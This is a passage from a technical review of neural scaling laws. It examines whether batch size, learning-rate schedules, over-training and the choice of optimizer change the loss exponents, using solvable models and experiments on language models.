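The last condition excludes most of the models in public batch-size experiments. Bu and colleagues did apply the method to a public collection of models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, all trained on 100 tokens per parameter. For one training dataset, average errors on 11 test sets ranged from 0.3 to 1.3 percent, but the largest errors ranged from 3.5 to 6.9 percent.

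Batch size isn't on the list because these experiments didn't vary it as models grew. All the runs in the main text used about 1 million tokens per batch, so larger budgets meant more steps. The exponent of 0.091 was therefore measured at a fixed batch size. A series with 4 million tokens per batch could also collapse onto a single curve and still have a different exponent, because collapse only shows that the curves within a series have the same shape. Collapse also doesn't show that the settings are the best ones. In one test, Bu and colleagues multiplied the learning rate and weight decay of every run by a common factor, and the curves collapsed at all four values they tried, from a quarter of the best value to 2.5 times it.

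### Training small models for longer

Developers often train a model on far more tokens than the compute-optimal number, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Whether this over-training changes the exponent depends on how the experimenter chooses the series of training runs.

Suppose every model trains on R tokens per parameter, so that D = R × N. If α and β are equal, the reducible loss in the Chinchilla law becomes

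(A + B/R^β)/N^β

R appears only in the coefficient, so series with different amounts of over-training have parallel curves, whether plotted against model size or compute. In the refitted law, α and β are close but not equal, so the curves should be nearly parallel.

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on various numbers of tokens. They predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens from runs that used 300 times less compute. That model saw about 640 tokens per parameter, 32 times the usual compute-optimal ratio. The forecast suggests that loss scales predictably with over-training, which is consistent with stable exponents, but predicting one run doesn't measure an exponent.

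Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-Scaling Laws*, studied more than 400 models of 20 million to 7 billion parameters. They grouped the results by tokens per parameter and fitted loss as a power law in compute within each group. The exponent fell as the ratio rose to 50, then stayed near 0.052 up to a ratio of 1,700. They call this slowdown in improvement sub-scaling and attribute it to redundant data and a poor division of compute between model size and data.

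But these fits have no floor. A law with constant exponents can produce most of the same decline. The table shows this with the slopes that the refitted Chinchilla law gives between models of 100 million and 1 billion parameters.

| Tokens per parameter | Compute slope of reducible loss | Compute slope of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.180 | 0.079 |
| 20 | 0.178 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 0.178 | 0.060 |
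| 200 | 0.177 | 0.053 |
| 1,700 | 0.175 | 0.046 |

The slope of total loss drops by more than 40 percent down the table as the models get closer to the floor, while the slope of reducible loss hardly changes. The calculation doesn't reproduce the plateau above 50 tokens per parameter. The plateau may come from the choice of models. Chen and colleagues had too little compute to over-train their larger models as heavily as the small ones, so at the highest ratios their series contains mostly small models, which are further from the floor and have steeper slopes.

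Their final law does include a floor, and its exponents are constant:

L = 1.372 + 61.929 × R_N/N^0.272 + 455.345 × R_D/D^0.289

The multipliers R_N and R_D depend only on the number of tokens per parameter, and both rise from 1.5 towards 2 as this ratio increases. At a fixed ratio they are constant, so over-training again changes only the coefficients. When a single model is trained on more tokens, both multipliers grow, so returns diminish faster than in the ordinary law. Going from 20 to 1,700 tokens per parameter lowers the loss of a 100-million-parameter model by 0.77 nats, compared with 1.04 nats if the multipliers stayed at their starting values.

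This law predicted heavily trained runs better than the ordinary law did. For training on 500 billion tokens, its average error was 0.16 percent, compared with 2.45 percent. For 5 billion tokens, the ordinary law was slightly more accurate. However, Chen and colleagues trained with a cosine schedule, fitted the smaller models' curves on the first quarter of training, and predicted the rest. The errors therefore reflect both over-training and the changing learning rate, and neither law includes the learning rate.

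They rule out batch size and learning rate as causes of sub-scaling because poor settings raised the loss from the start instead of slowing its later fall. Their own finding that the best batch size grows as the loss falls, regardless of model size or tokens per parameter, casts doubt on this. A constant batch size that suits the early part of a long run would become too small later, and progress would slow.

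### Which comparisons keep tokens per parameter fixed?

Some of the disagreement about run length disappears once the series are sorted by what grows with the token budget.

| Experiment | Tokens per parameter | Slope measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues | Fixed within each series | Compute exponent |
| Qiu and colleagues, chess | Nearly fixed | Compute exponent |
| Chen and colleagues, grouped fits | Fixed within each group | Compute slope of total loss |
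| Chen and colleagues, single models | Rising | Data slope at fixed model size |
| Tissue and colleagues; Luo and colleagues | Rising | Fall in loss with summed learning rate, for one model |

The model-size and data terms shrink together when tokens per parameter are fixed, but only the data term shrinks when a single model trains for longer, so the model-size term acts as part of the floor. With the same constants, the refitted Chinchilla law gives an exponent of 0.178 for the first kind of series and 0.366 for the second. If the fit omits the floor, its slope in the second case also falls towards zero as the model approaches its limit. Slower progress in an over-trained model is therefore compatible with the constant compute exponent that Bu and colleagues found.

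## In which solvable models does the training recipe change the exponent?

In a language model, the internal features, gradient noise and learning rate all change during training, so it is hard to trace a change of slope to one cause. Theorists therefore study the linear random-feature model, in which they can calculate the loss at every step. This model passes each input through a fixed random matrix to produce N features, then predicts a number as a weighted sum of those features. Training adjusts only the weights, using plain SGD on squared error. Each label is a linear function of the input plus random noise, which corresponds to the irreducible loss. Every batch contains fresh examples, so D = M × K still holds, with examples in place of tokens.

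### How exponential curves add up to a power law

The inputs vary along many independent directions, or modes, some much more than others. Without gradient noise, SGD learns each mode separately, and the squared error in a mode with variance λ shrinks as e^(−2λT). Here T is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, which theorists call intrinsic time. No single mode follows a power law, but their sum can. Suppose that mode j has variance j^(−b) and at first contributes j^(−c) to the loss. After intrinsic time T, training has nearly finished the modes with variance well above 1/T and has hardly touched those well below it. It has therefore learned roughly the first T^(1/b) modes, and the rest add up to a loss of about

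T^(−s), where s = (c − 1)/b

With b = 5 and c = 3.5, s is 0.5. Training for 32 times as long doubles the number of learned modes and cuts the remaining loss by a factor of 5.7.

A model with N features can learn only about N modes, however long it trains, so its loss stops falling at about N^(−(c−1)). Loss can therefore fall at different rates with training time and with model size, as Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) point out in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*. In the example, the time exponent is 0.5 and the model-size exponent is 2.5. When noise is small enough to ignore, the compute exponent is (c − 1)/(1 + b), or 0.42.

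The individual modes don't have to follow power laws. Wang, Liu and Chen prove that the unlearned part of the loss follows a power law if and only if the combined contribution of modes with variance below 1/T also follows one. Power-law variances aren't sufficient either. In one of their simulations, the variances fell as j^(−0.8), but the target depended almost entirely on the first few modes. The loss at first dropped faster than any power of T, then settled into T^(−0.75), with the exponent determined entirely by gradient noise.

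### Forcing and memory

With noise included, Wang, Liu and Chen split the loss after k steps, not counting the label noise itself, into two parts:

R(k) = F(k) + Σ J(k − 1 − i) × (R(i) + σ²)

The forcing term F is the loss from the part of the target that the model hasn't learned. The memory term is the sum over all earlier steps i. Step i adds noise to the weights in proportion to R(i) + σ², where σ² is the variance of the label noise, and J is the share of the noise from step i that remains at step k.

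At constant settings, J is proportional to η²/M. One unit of intrinsic time T contains 1/η steps, so the noise added per unit is proportional to η/M. Halving the learning rate therefore reduces this noise as much as doubling the batch size. Label noise matters because R(i) shrinks during training and σ² doesn't. In Bordelon and colleagues' simulations without label noise, small batches raised the loss but didn't make it level off. Qiu and colleagues found that gradient variance follows the reducible loss, which resembles this case without label noise.

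Old noise fades as a power of its age, with exponent q = 2 − 1/b. Suppose q is above 1 and the ratio M/η grows as T^h. The noise part of the loss then falls as T^(−h), but never faster than T^(−q), because noise from the earliest steps fades only at that rate. If the noise part falls faster than the forcing term, the loss keeps its original power law. If it falls more slowly, it eventually dominates and sets the exponent. If M/η stays constant, the noise part never declines, and the loss stops following a power law. When q is below 1, noise accumulates, and M/η must grow faster than T^(1−q) for the noise part to fall at all.

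For b = 5 and c = 3.5, s is 0.5 and q is 1.8, which gives these exponents:

| Growth of M/η | Effect on the power law | Exponent in T | Exponent in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Destroyed | 0 | 0 |
| T^0.25 | Changed | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| T^0.5 | On the boundary | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| T | Preserved | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last column follows because D, the sum of the batch sizes over all steps, grows as T^(1+h). A recipe can preserve the power law in intrinsic time and still use data inefficiently. A ratio that grows in proportion to T suppresses noise more than necessary, using examples that could have gone into further learning.

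These exponents are the same whether the learning rate falls or the batch grows, but the exponent in the number of steps, K, differs. In the boundary case, loss falls as K^(−0.33) if the learning rate falls at constant batch size, and as K^(−0.5) if the batch grows at constant learning rate.

### What a better schedule gains

Along every path in the table, M/η changes as a power of T, and no path has an exponent above 0.33 in D. A schedule designed for a known run length can do better by keeping the learning rate high while the model learns and reducing the noise late, because most of the old noise has faded by the end. Bordelon and Mori (2026) derived the best schedule for a constant batch size in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*. They call a task hard if b is larger than c, which makes the later modes very slow to learn, and easy if b is smaller than c.

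| Schedule | Exponent in D | Hard task (b = 5, c = 3.5) | Easy task (b = 2, c = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant learning rate | (c−1)/(c−1+b) | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Best power-law decay from the start | (c−1)/(c−1+b) | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Best schedule of any shape | (c−1)/max(b, c) | 0.50 | 0.71 |

On the hard task, the best schedule holds the learning rate at the highest stable value, then lowers it over a final fraction of the run that shrinks as K^(−1/6). On the easy task, the best schedule lowers the learning rate throughout the run, from a peak that shrinks as K^(−0.43). When Bordelon and Mori optimized the schedules numerically, the fitted exponents matched these predictions.

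Familiar learning-rate schedules achieve nearly the same gain. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the whole loss curve under any schedule. By this formula, exponential decay and constant-then-decay both reach the exponents in the last row, apart from logarithmic factors. Those factors can change the fitted exponent. On the hard task, exponential decay gives a loss proportional to (D/log D)^(−0.5), so the average exponent between a million and a billion examples is 0.47 rather than 0.5. When the experimenter also chooses the best model size, replacing a constant learning rate with constant-then-decay raises the compute exponent from 0.29 to 0.42 on the hard task and from 0.45 to 0.56 on the easy one.

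The envelope claim is therefore true in this model. The slope depends on the shape of the schedule even though each row of the table uses the best learning rate for every budget.

The fixed-batch claim is false here if the experimenter retunes the learning rate. For a constant learning rate, Li, Chen and colleagues' law gives a loss above the floor of about

N^(−(c−1)) + (ηD/M)^(−s) + σ²η/M

Batch size appears only in the ratio η/M, so any constant batch size can give the same loss at a given D, as long as the matching learning rate is stable. If the learning rate instead stays constant across budgets, the last term becomes a floor that depends on batch size.

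The stability limit also restricts how fast the batch size M can grow between runs. With a constant learning rate, the best η/M shrinks as D^(−s/(1+s)), so M can grow as fast as D^0.33 on the hard task without reducing the exponent. With the best schedule, M cannot grow with D on the hard task without reducing the exponent, because the learning rate is already at its limit for most of the run. If M grew as D^0.5, so would the number of steps K, and the exponent would drop from 0.50 to 0.25.

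### Growing the batch instead of lowering the learning rate

Increasing the batch size during a run can reduce noise, as lowering the learning rate does. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best batch-size schedule for a constant learning rate. This schedule gives the same exponents in D as the best learning-rate schedule, 0.50 on the hard task and 0.71 on the easy one. On the easy task it also saves steps, because the number of steps K grows only as D^0.57. The loss therefore falls as K^(−1.25).

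The batch should grow throughout an easy task. On a hard task, it should stay at its minimum until near the end of the run and only then grow, because small batches allow more steps.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested switching to a larger batch late in training, on language models with up to 1.1 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. Soon after the switch, the loss fell to that of a run that had used the larger batch from the start, at the same number of steps, but the run with the late switch had used fewer tokens. In one comparison of switching points, the final loss was lowest when the switch came after about 70 percent of the tokens. These tests show that the timing of the switch affects the loss at a given budget, but they don't compare slopes across budgets.

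### Tests on small language models trained with SGD

Wang, Liu and Chen tested whether intrinsic time and M/η also organize the loss of real transformers. They trained the models with plain SGD in nanoGPT, a compact public code base for GPT-style models.

One experiment took a 30-million-parameter model partway through training and continued it in eleven runs with the same batch size but different rates of learning-rate decay. All the runs ended at the same intrinsic time. Faster decay gave a lower loss, with smaller gains at the fastest rates, as the limit on noise reduction predicts. But a lower learning rate needs more steps to cover the same intrinsic time. By the paper's formula, the run with the fastest decay took 80 times as many steps, and therefore tokens, after the split as the run with no decay. The experiment shows that intrinsic time alone doesn't determine the loss, but it doesn't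 show that faster decay is a better use of data.

A more controlled test trained a 300-million-parameter model on 6.5 billion tokens. After 5.2 billion tokens of shared training, one copy kept its batch size at 4,096 tokens while its learning rate fell by up to a factor of ten. Another kept its learning rate while its batch size grew by the same factors. Both copies trained on the same tokens and had the same M/η at each intrinsic time. Their loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against intrinsic time, although they took different numbers of steps. This held for both decay shapes tested, a smooth exponential and a two-stage drop.

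For the third test, they fitted a seven-parameter formula with a forcing term and a memory term to the run whose learning rate fell in two stages. Without refitting, the formula predicted the loss curves of the matching run with a growing batch and both runs with smooth decay. Li, Chen and colleagues had already made similar predictions across learning-rate schedules for models of 400 million and 1 billion parameters. These predictions are good tests of the loss curve's form but weaker tests of the exponent, because the schedules in the 300-million-parameter runs differ only over the last fifth of training and no series of runs covers different token budgets.

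The fitted exponents were as follows:

| Model and training text | Forcing exponent s | Memory exponent q |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million, OpenWebText | 0.374 | 1.017 |
| 124 million, FineWeb | 0.405 | 0.952 |
| 124 million, peS2o (scientific papers) | 0.365 | 0.995 |
| 300 million, OpenWebText | 0.291 | 0.989 |

The forcing exponents fall on both sides of Liu and Gore's one third, while the memory exponents are all close to 1. Since q = 2 − 1/b, b = 1 when q = 1, and the formulas for the best constant learning rate and the best schedule then give the same exponent. With the values in the first row, the two data exponents are 0.272 and 0.276. If these fits describe language models correctly, the shape of the schedule changes the level of the loss curve but hardly affects its slope. This agrees with Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues' result for convex losses.

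This inference depends on values fitted over a limited range. Wang, Liu and Chen describe q ≈ 1 as an effective value, not a measurement of how noise fades in the long run. Their theorem also excludes the boundary case q = 1, because logarithms replace simple powers there.

The evidence on whether language modelling is an easy or a hard task is mixed. A b close to 1 makes it easy. Bordelon and Mori also classify it as easy, because the best learning rate of their GPT-style models shifted with run length even when the schedule included decay. Their image classifiers behaved like the hard case. However, language models benefit from increasing the batch size late in training, which Wang, Li and colleagues' theory predicts for hard tasks. That prediction concerns very large D, so a late switch might also be best for an easy task at ordinary budgets.

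### When the optimizer changes the exponent

SignSGD, a proxy for Adam, moves every parameter by the same distance at each step. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) compares it with SGD in the random-feature model, using one example per step and no label noise.

Switching from SGD to signSGD can increase the compute exponent, mainly where noise limits SGD. Kim and colleagues compared the two using the best constant learning rate for each optimizer and model size. With b = 1.4 and c = 3.6, the exponent is 0.64 for SGD and 0.72 for signSGD, but for many values of b and c the two exponents are equal. SignSGD learns the remaining modes faster because its updates, unlike SGD's, don't shrink as the loss falls. However, its noise doesn't fade unless the learning rate falls. Holding the learning rate constant and then decaying it can increase signSGD's exponent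 from 0.33 to at least 0.35 when b and c are both 2.

The theory covers only a batch size of one, but Kim and colleagues ran simulations with batches of 10 and 128. The measured exponents for loss and model size were within 0.042 of the theoretical values. This is modest evidence against the fixed-batch claim for signSGD, at least in the random-feature model.

They also trained five small transformers with AdamW and SGD, using 1,024 tokens per step, a constant learning rate and 100,000 steps. The compute exponent was 0.021 for AdamW and 0.005 for SGD. A hundredfold increase in compute would reduce total loss by 9 percent with AdamW and 2 percent with SGD.

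The direction agrees with the theory, but the test can't establish that the slopes would still differ after tuning. The models have only about 0.2 to 2.5 million parameters outside their vocabulary matrices, and the batches are very small. Extrapolated to this budget of about 100 million tokens, Step Law gives an optimal batch size of about 22,000 tokens, and Bergsma and colleagues' rule gives about 73,000. Kim and colleagues describe no learning-rate search for this comparison. In a related test of noise, they gave both optimizers the same two learning rates, although SGD usually needs a much higher learning rate than AdamW to train a transformer. The gap between 0.021 and 0.005 may therefore partly reflect poor tuning of SGD.

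### Do these results hold for tuned AdamW?

The SGD model differs from experiments mainly at small batch sizes. In the model, a small batch wastes no data if the learning rate is retuned. In Bergsma and colleagues' experiments with AdamW, the smallest batches did worse than medium ones. The cause could be incomplete tuning or AdamW's normalized updates.

The Muon results support the second explanation. When Wang, Liu and Chen repeated the matched 300-million-parameter runs with Muon, the curves coincided only after they replaced M/η with M/η² and measured time by summing the squares of the learning rates. They found both changes by calibration rather than deriving them from the theory. If M/η is the right quantity, the best learning rate for a given token budget should grow in proportion to M; if M/η² is, it should grow as M^0.5. Ajroldi and colleagues measured roughly M^0.80 for the OpenEuroLLM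 models, which matches neither prediction.

SignSGD may be a better guide to AdamW than SGD is. Kim and colleagues conjecture that Adam has the same exponents as signSGD when Adam's average of squared gradients covers enough steps, and their measurements of Adam in the random-feature model agree. But that model's features are fixed, so it doesn't capture how a transformer's features change during training.

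Bordelon and colleagues estimated b at 2.0 and c at 1.15 from the features of untrained image classifiers, which gives a compute exponent of 0.05. Networks restricted to those initial features followed this prediction closely. Ordinary networks, which can learn new features, had substantially different exponents and improved faster with compute. A training recipe could therefore also change the exponent by changing which features a network learns, and models with fixed features can't capture this effect.

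## Is there one fixed exponent once every setting is tuned?

In the random-feature model, power laws in the data set the exponents, and the training recipe can change them. Liu and Gore argue that today's language models work differently. For a large, well-trained model, they write the loss as

L = E + c_T/T^(1/3) + c_w/w + c_ℓ/ℓ

where T is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, w is the model's width (the length of the vector that represents each token) and ℓ is its number of layers. Data and architecture change the three coefficients but leave the exponents at 1/3, 1 and 1.

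The width term arises because a language model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and the interference between them shrinks as 1/w. The depth term arises because successive layers make similar small corrections, and averaging over ℓ layers partly cancels their errors, leaving an error of about 1/ℓ. In a simplified network, the error can fall faster, as 1/ℓ³, if the layers act as steps of one smooth process, but Liu and Gore find that 1/ℓ fits measurements on language models better.

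The compute exponent follows from these terms. A transformer has about 12w²ℓ parameters outside its vocabulary matrices, so doubling both width and depth takes eight times the parameters and halves the width and depth terms. If T grows in proportion to the token budget D, halving the time term takes eight times the tokens. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 64 times the compute, so the exponent is 1/6. With the coefficients that Liu and Gore fit to the Chinchilla runs, a model of width 4,096 with 64 layers has about 12.9 billion parameters and should train on 469 billion tokens. The time, width and depth terms are then 0.140, 0.093 and 0.047 nats, a ratio of 3:2:1 that is the best division at every budget.

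### How softmax produces the one third

The last layer of a language model scores each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. When the right token is nearly certain, the model can lower its loss only by widening the gap between that token's score and the others. The gradient that widens this gap weakens as the gap grows.

A single softmax layer that learns to pick the right class with certainty shows how this gives an exponent of one third. Lee, Basil, Liu and Gore study this case in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*. Let W be the overall size of the layer's weights, and suppose that the weights already point in the right direction, so only W has to grow. If the top two scores for an input would differ by δ at W = 1, the loss on that input is about

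ln(1 + e^(−Wδ))

Inputs with δ well above 1/W add almost nothing to the loss. Almost all of it comes from near-ties, whose share of inputs is proportional to 1/W, so the average loss is too. Gradient descent increases W in proportion to the slope of this loss, which is proportional to 1/W². W³ therefore grows in proportion to T, and the loss falls as T^(−1/3), so halving the loss takes eight times as long.

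The argument requires only that some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a tie, at a finite, nonzero rate, so it doesn't depend on a power law in the data.

### The fits to three model families

Liu and Gore test their formula on the Pythia models, the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Farseer, a large public set of training runs. They fix the exponents at the theoretical values and fit only the coefficients and the floor, then let the exponents vary as a check.

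| Models | Data left out | Exponents when free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 8 models with 13 checkpoints each | First one or two checkpoints; two smallest models for width and depth | Time 0.31 to 0.37 (four models) |
| Chinchilla, 245 runs | 10 runs with the fewest tokens | Data 0.34, width 0.87, depth 0.97 |
| Farseer, 404 runs | 80 runs with the highest loss | Data 0.349, model size 0.30 |

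The freely fitted exponents are close to the predicted ones, but the choice of data favors the prediction. For Chinchilla and Farseer, Liu and Gore chose how many runs to leave out by minimizing the standard errors of the fixed-exponent fit. This favors dropping runs that disagree with an exponent of one third, and the check with free exponents uses only the remaining runs. Dropping undertrained runs is reasonable because the theory doesn't apply to them, but Liu and Gore dropped a fifth of the Farseer data, which is a large share.

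The test of the compute exponent is weaker. To find the lowest loss at each compute budget, Liu and Gore fit a curve whose terms already have exponents of 1/3. They then fit a line with the exponent fixed at 1/6. The close match shows the law is consistent with the data, but another exponent might also match closely.

Other groups' fits agree better on the data exponent than on the compute exponent. Shuai and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Schaipp (in the direct fit) and Besiroglu and colleagues included a floor in their fits and found data exponents from 0.286 to 0.366. The compute exponents include 0.177 for Microsoft's models, which is close to 1/6, and 0.091 for Bu and colleagues' models, which may be this small because the fitted floor is too low.

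None of the three families provides a direct test of the effect of batch size. All the Pythia models used 2 million tokens per batch. Their data coefficient is about twice Chinchilla's, so they need eight times as many tokens to reach the same data term. Liu and Gore suggest that the large constant batch may be part of the reason, in which case batch size would affect the coefficient rather than the exponent.

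However, their conversion from training time to data depends on how the learning rate η and batch size M grow with the data D. If the learning rate is constant during a run, the training time is T = ηD/M. If η also grows as the square root of M, as Liu and Gore assume, and M grows as D^0.383, as Bergsma and colleagues measured, then T grows only as D^0.81, and a time exponent of 1/3 becomes a data exponent of 0.27. An experiment has to measure the tuned data exponent directly to show that it is 1/3.

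### Different time exponents, one data exponent

Lee and colleagues made that measurement in the single softmax layer, which had 128 classes and 32 input dimensions. A fixed teacher matrix supplied the correct class for every input, and each step used fresh examples. They compared seven optimizers: SGD, Adam, three forms between those two, Muon and SignGD. They ran each optimizer for 10,000 steps at every combination of 16 learning rates and eight batch sizes, from 16 to 2,048 examples.

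With SGD, the loss fell as K^(−0.34) at every learning rate shown, but no single exponent described the curves for Adam. Lee and colleagues therefore split the loss into two parts. The radial loss is the loss a layer with the same W would have if its weights pointed exactly in the teacher's direction. The tangential loss is the rest, which arises because gradient noise keeps pushing the weights off that direction. Each part followed its own power law in the number of steps, with exponents α_r and α_t. The longer runs in the table lasted 100,000 steps, and their exponents come from the last 70,000.

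| Optimizer | Radial exponent α_r | Tangential exponent α_t | 2α_r + α_t | Tuned data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.35 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 0.341 |
| Adam | 0.48 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 0.341 |
| Adam, longer runs | 0.415 | 0.154 | 0.985 | 0.336 |
| Muon, longer runs | 0.421 | 0.118 | 0.960 | 0.330 |

The time exponents differ widely, but 2α_r + α_t is always close to 1. To explain this, Lee and colleagues assume that an optimizer multiplies the gradient by a factor that grows as W^φ. SGD has φ = 0. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which shrinks as W^(−1/2), so its φ should be 1/2. W then grows at a rate proportional to W^(φ−2), and the radial loss, 1/W, falls with exponent

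α_r = 1/(3 − φ)

Noise holds the tangential loss at a level proportional to ηW^(φ−1), which falls with exponent

α_t = (1 − φ)/(3 − φ)

Twice the first exponent plus the second equals (3 − φ)/(3 − φ) = 1 for any φ. An optimizer with a larger φ increases W faster but also amplifies the noise more.

The same trade-off determines the tuned data exponent. Raising the learning rate enough to halve the radial loss quadruples the tangential loss, so the square of the radial loss times the tangential loss doesn't depend on the learning rate. At a fixed batch size, this product falls as D^(−(2α_r + α_t)), or 1/D. The total loss is lowest when the radial loss is twice the tangential loss. With that ratio fixed, the product is proportional to the cube of either loss, so both losses and their total fall as D^(−1/3).

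This also explains how a single Adam run can appear to follow the one-third law. At the budget that suits its learning rate, two thirds of the loss is radial and one third is tangential, so the local slope is (2 × 0.48 + 0.08)/3, or 0.35. The curve is steeper before that point and shallower after it. Pythia's time exponents of 0.31 to 0.37 are compatible with this explanation, but they may also include some benefit from its decaying learning rate, which T alone doesn't capture.

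In this theory, batch size M matters little as long as the experimenter retunes the learning rate η, because the two enter only as η/M for SGD and roughly η/M^0.5 for Adam. The measured best learning rate grew as M^0.97 for SGD and M^0.585 for Adam. With the learning rate tuned at each budget, the loss curves for different batch sizes agreed to within 1 percent for six of the seven optimizers. For those six, the fixed-batch claim is false in this model, and batch size hardly changes even the coefficient.

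### SignGD needs a growing batch

SignGD is the exception. Its slope rose from 0.06 with 16 examples per batch to 0.33 with 2,048, even with the best learning rate at every budget. When Lee and colleagues chose the batch size as well as the learning rate for each budget, the exponent was 0.315, or 0.327 without the smaller budgets.

At a fixed batch size, the exponent also shrinks as training data increase. In a separate set of runs with 64 examples per batch, it was 0.188 over all budgets but only 0.080 over the last tenfold increase in data. With 256 examples per batch, it was 0.280 over all budgets and 0.240 over the last tenfold increase. This flattening resembles what the three-term law predicts at a fixed batch size, where the batch term acts as a floor.

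SignGD's best batch size grows with the budget, probably because near-ties become rare as W grows. Most small batches then contain no near-ties, so their gradient is tiny and carries little information. SGD then takes a tiny step, but SignGD ignores the gradient's size and takes a full step. Larger batches reduce this problem because they are more likely to include a near-tie.

For SignGD, the fixed-batch claim is true, but the tuned envelope's exponent stays near one third, at least for a while. In runs of 100,000 steps, it moved away from one third late in training, even with the best of the eight batch sizes. A batch of 2,048 may have been too small by then.

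The exception matters for language models because Adam can behave like SignGD. Lee and colleagues' main experiments used a β2 of 0.999, which averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps. When they reduced β2 to 0.9 or 0.5, Adam also stopped following the one-third law, because the average tracked individual bursts of gradient and the updates became close to pure signs. Language models usually use 0.95, which lies between the values that followed the law and those that didn't. Language-model batches are also far larger than those in the experiments, which should make the bursts milder. Nobody has shown whether ordinary AdamW training follows the law.

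### Schedules and the limit on the learning rate

All these results come from runs with a constant learning rate. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with learning-rate schedules for SGD and Adam, tuning the peak learning rate at every budget. In one version they limited the peak to 2.5 times the best constant learning rate for that budget, and in the other they set no limit. The table gives the results for Adam, and SGD showed the same pattern.

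| Schedule | Data exponent, limited peak | Loss relative to constant rate, limited peak | Data exponent, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.332 | 1 | 0.332 |
| Cosine to 10 percent of peak | 0.334 | 0.67 | 0.322 |
| Cosine to zero | 0.344 | 0.65 | 0.705 |
| Constant, then decay over the last 20 percent | 0.359 | 0.51 | 0.580 |

When the peak learning rate is limited, schedules lower the loss by a third to a half but hardly change the slope of the curve. Without the limit, schedules that end at zero make the curve about twice as steep, because the best peak learning rate keeps rising with the budget. For SGD with a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the best peak rose from 100 to 1,000, while the best constant rate was 16. A single layer can train at such high learning rates, but a deep network would become unstable.

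The loss can't fall faster than W grows, so the limit on W's growth also limits the exponent. If SGD's peak learning rate is bounded, T grows at most in proportion to D, so W grows as D^(1/3). Even a schedule that removed all the tangential loss would leave the radial loss, which falls as D^(−1/3). In the random-feature model, a good schedule raises the exponent because the best constant learning rate shrinks as the budget grows, and a late decay recovers the speed lost to that smaller rate. SGD's best constant learning rate in the softmax layer doesn't shrink, so a schedule can't raise the exponent in this way.

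For Adam, the result depends on how the learning rate is limited. Lee and colleagues defined the limit as a multiple of Adam's best constant learning rate, which falls roughly as D^(−0.23), so the limit fell too. If stability instead set the same limit at every budget, the radial loss could fall as D^(−1/(3−φ)), which is D^(−0.4) for φ = 1/2, and a late decay could remove most of the tangential loss. By the theory's formulas, the schedule could then raise Adam's tuned exponent from 0.33 to about 0.4. The envelope claim therefore remains open for Adam, even in this simple model.

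### Do optimizers change the slope for language models?

The softmax layer has no hidden layers, weight decay or irreducible loss, so the prediction also needs to be tested on language models. One way to test it is to compare optimizers. If a better optimizer saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, it leaves the exponent unchanged.

Liu and Gore cite an earlier study of Muon as evidence for a constant saving, but Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the saving shrinks as models grow. They compared eleven optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with 1 to 8 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. They calculated that, to reach the same loss, AdamW would need up to 1.4 times as many tokens as Muon and similar optimizers for the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion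 parameters. A law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the compute-optimal number of tokens.

Curves that cross can't have the same exponent and the same floor, so this result appears to contradict a universal exponent. But Muon's saving shrank with model size and, at least up to 520 million parameters, grew with the number of tokens for a given model, so its curve can't be described simply as steeper or shallower.

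Tuning could also explain why Muon's advantage shrinks. Wen and colleagues first tuned every setting, including batch size, in six small experiments, changing one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats. For the larger runs, they retuned only the settings whose best value had clearly moved. They retuned batch size for AdamW but not for Muon, because a single batch size had come within 0.0064 nats of Muon's best loss in all six experiments. The refitted Chinchilla law predicts that 1.1 times as many tokens would lower the loss by about 0.005 nats at 193 billion tokens, the largest budget for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. The 0.0064-nat tolerance for Muon's batch size is therefore larger than the advantage they were trying to measure. If Muon's best batch size also grows with the budget, a fixed one would hurt Muon most in the largest runs and could make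 its advantage shrink.

Batch size can change which optimizer performs best. A concurrent benchmark by Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi ranked two variants of Adam above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results largely to batch size, since the benchmark's most carefully tuned runs used 20,000 to 100,000 tokens per batch and theirs used at least 400,000. The Adam variants average out gradient noise, which helps most when batches are small.

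*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that, combined with Muon, reached AdamW's loss with about half the compute. The method keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed while the optimizer changes its direction, and learns separate scaling factors for the rows and columns. The saving didn't shrink across mixture-of-experts models with 270 million to 810 million active parameters, trained on 7.5 to 44 billion tokens, as you'd expect if the method changed the scaling law's coefficient but not its exponent.

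However, the range is too short to rule out a small change of slope. An exponent 5 percent larger would raise the saving only from a factor of 2 to about 2.3 over a twentyfold increase in compute. Hägele and colleagues also kept the batch at 524,288 tokens in all the scaling runs, which they list as a limitation. They did vary the batch size for the smallest model, adjusting the learning rate by a standard rule, and the advantage persisted, but a test at one model size can't show whether the slope changes.

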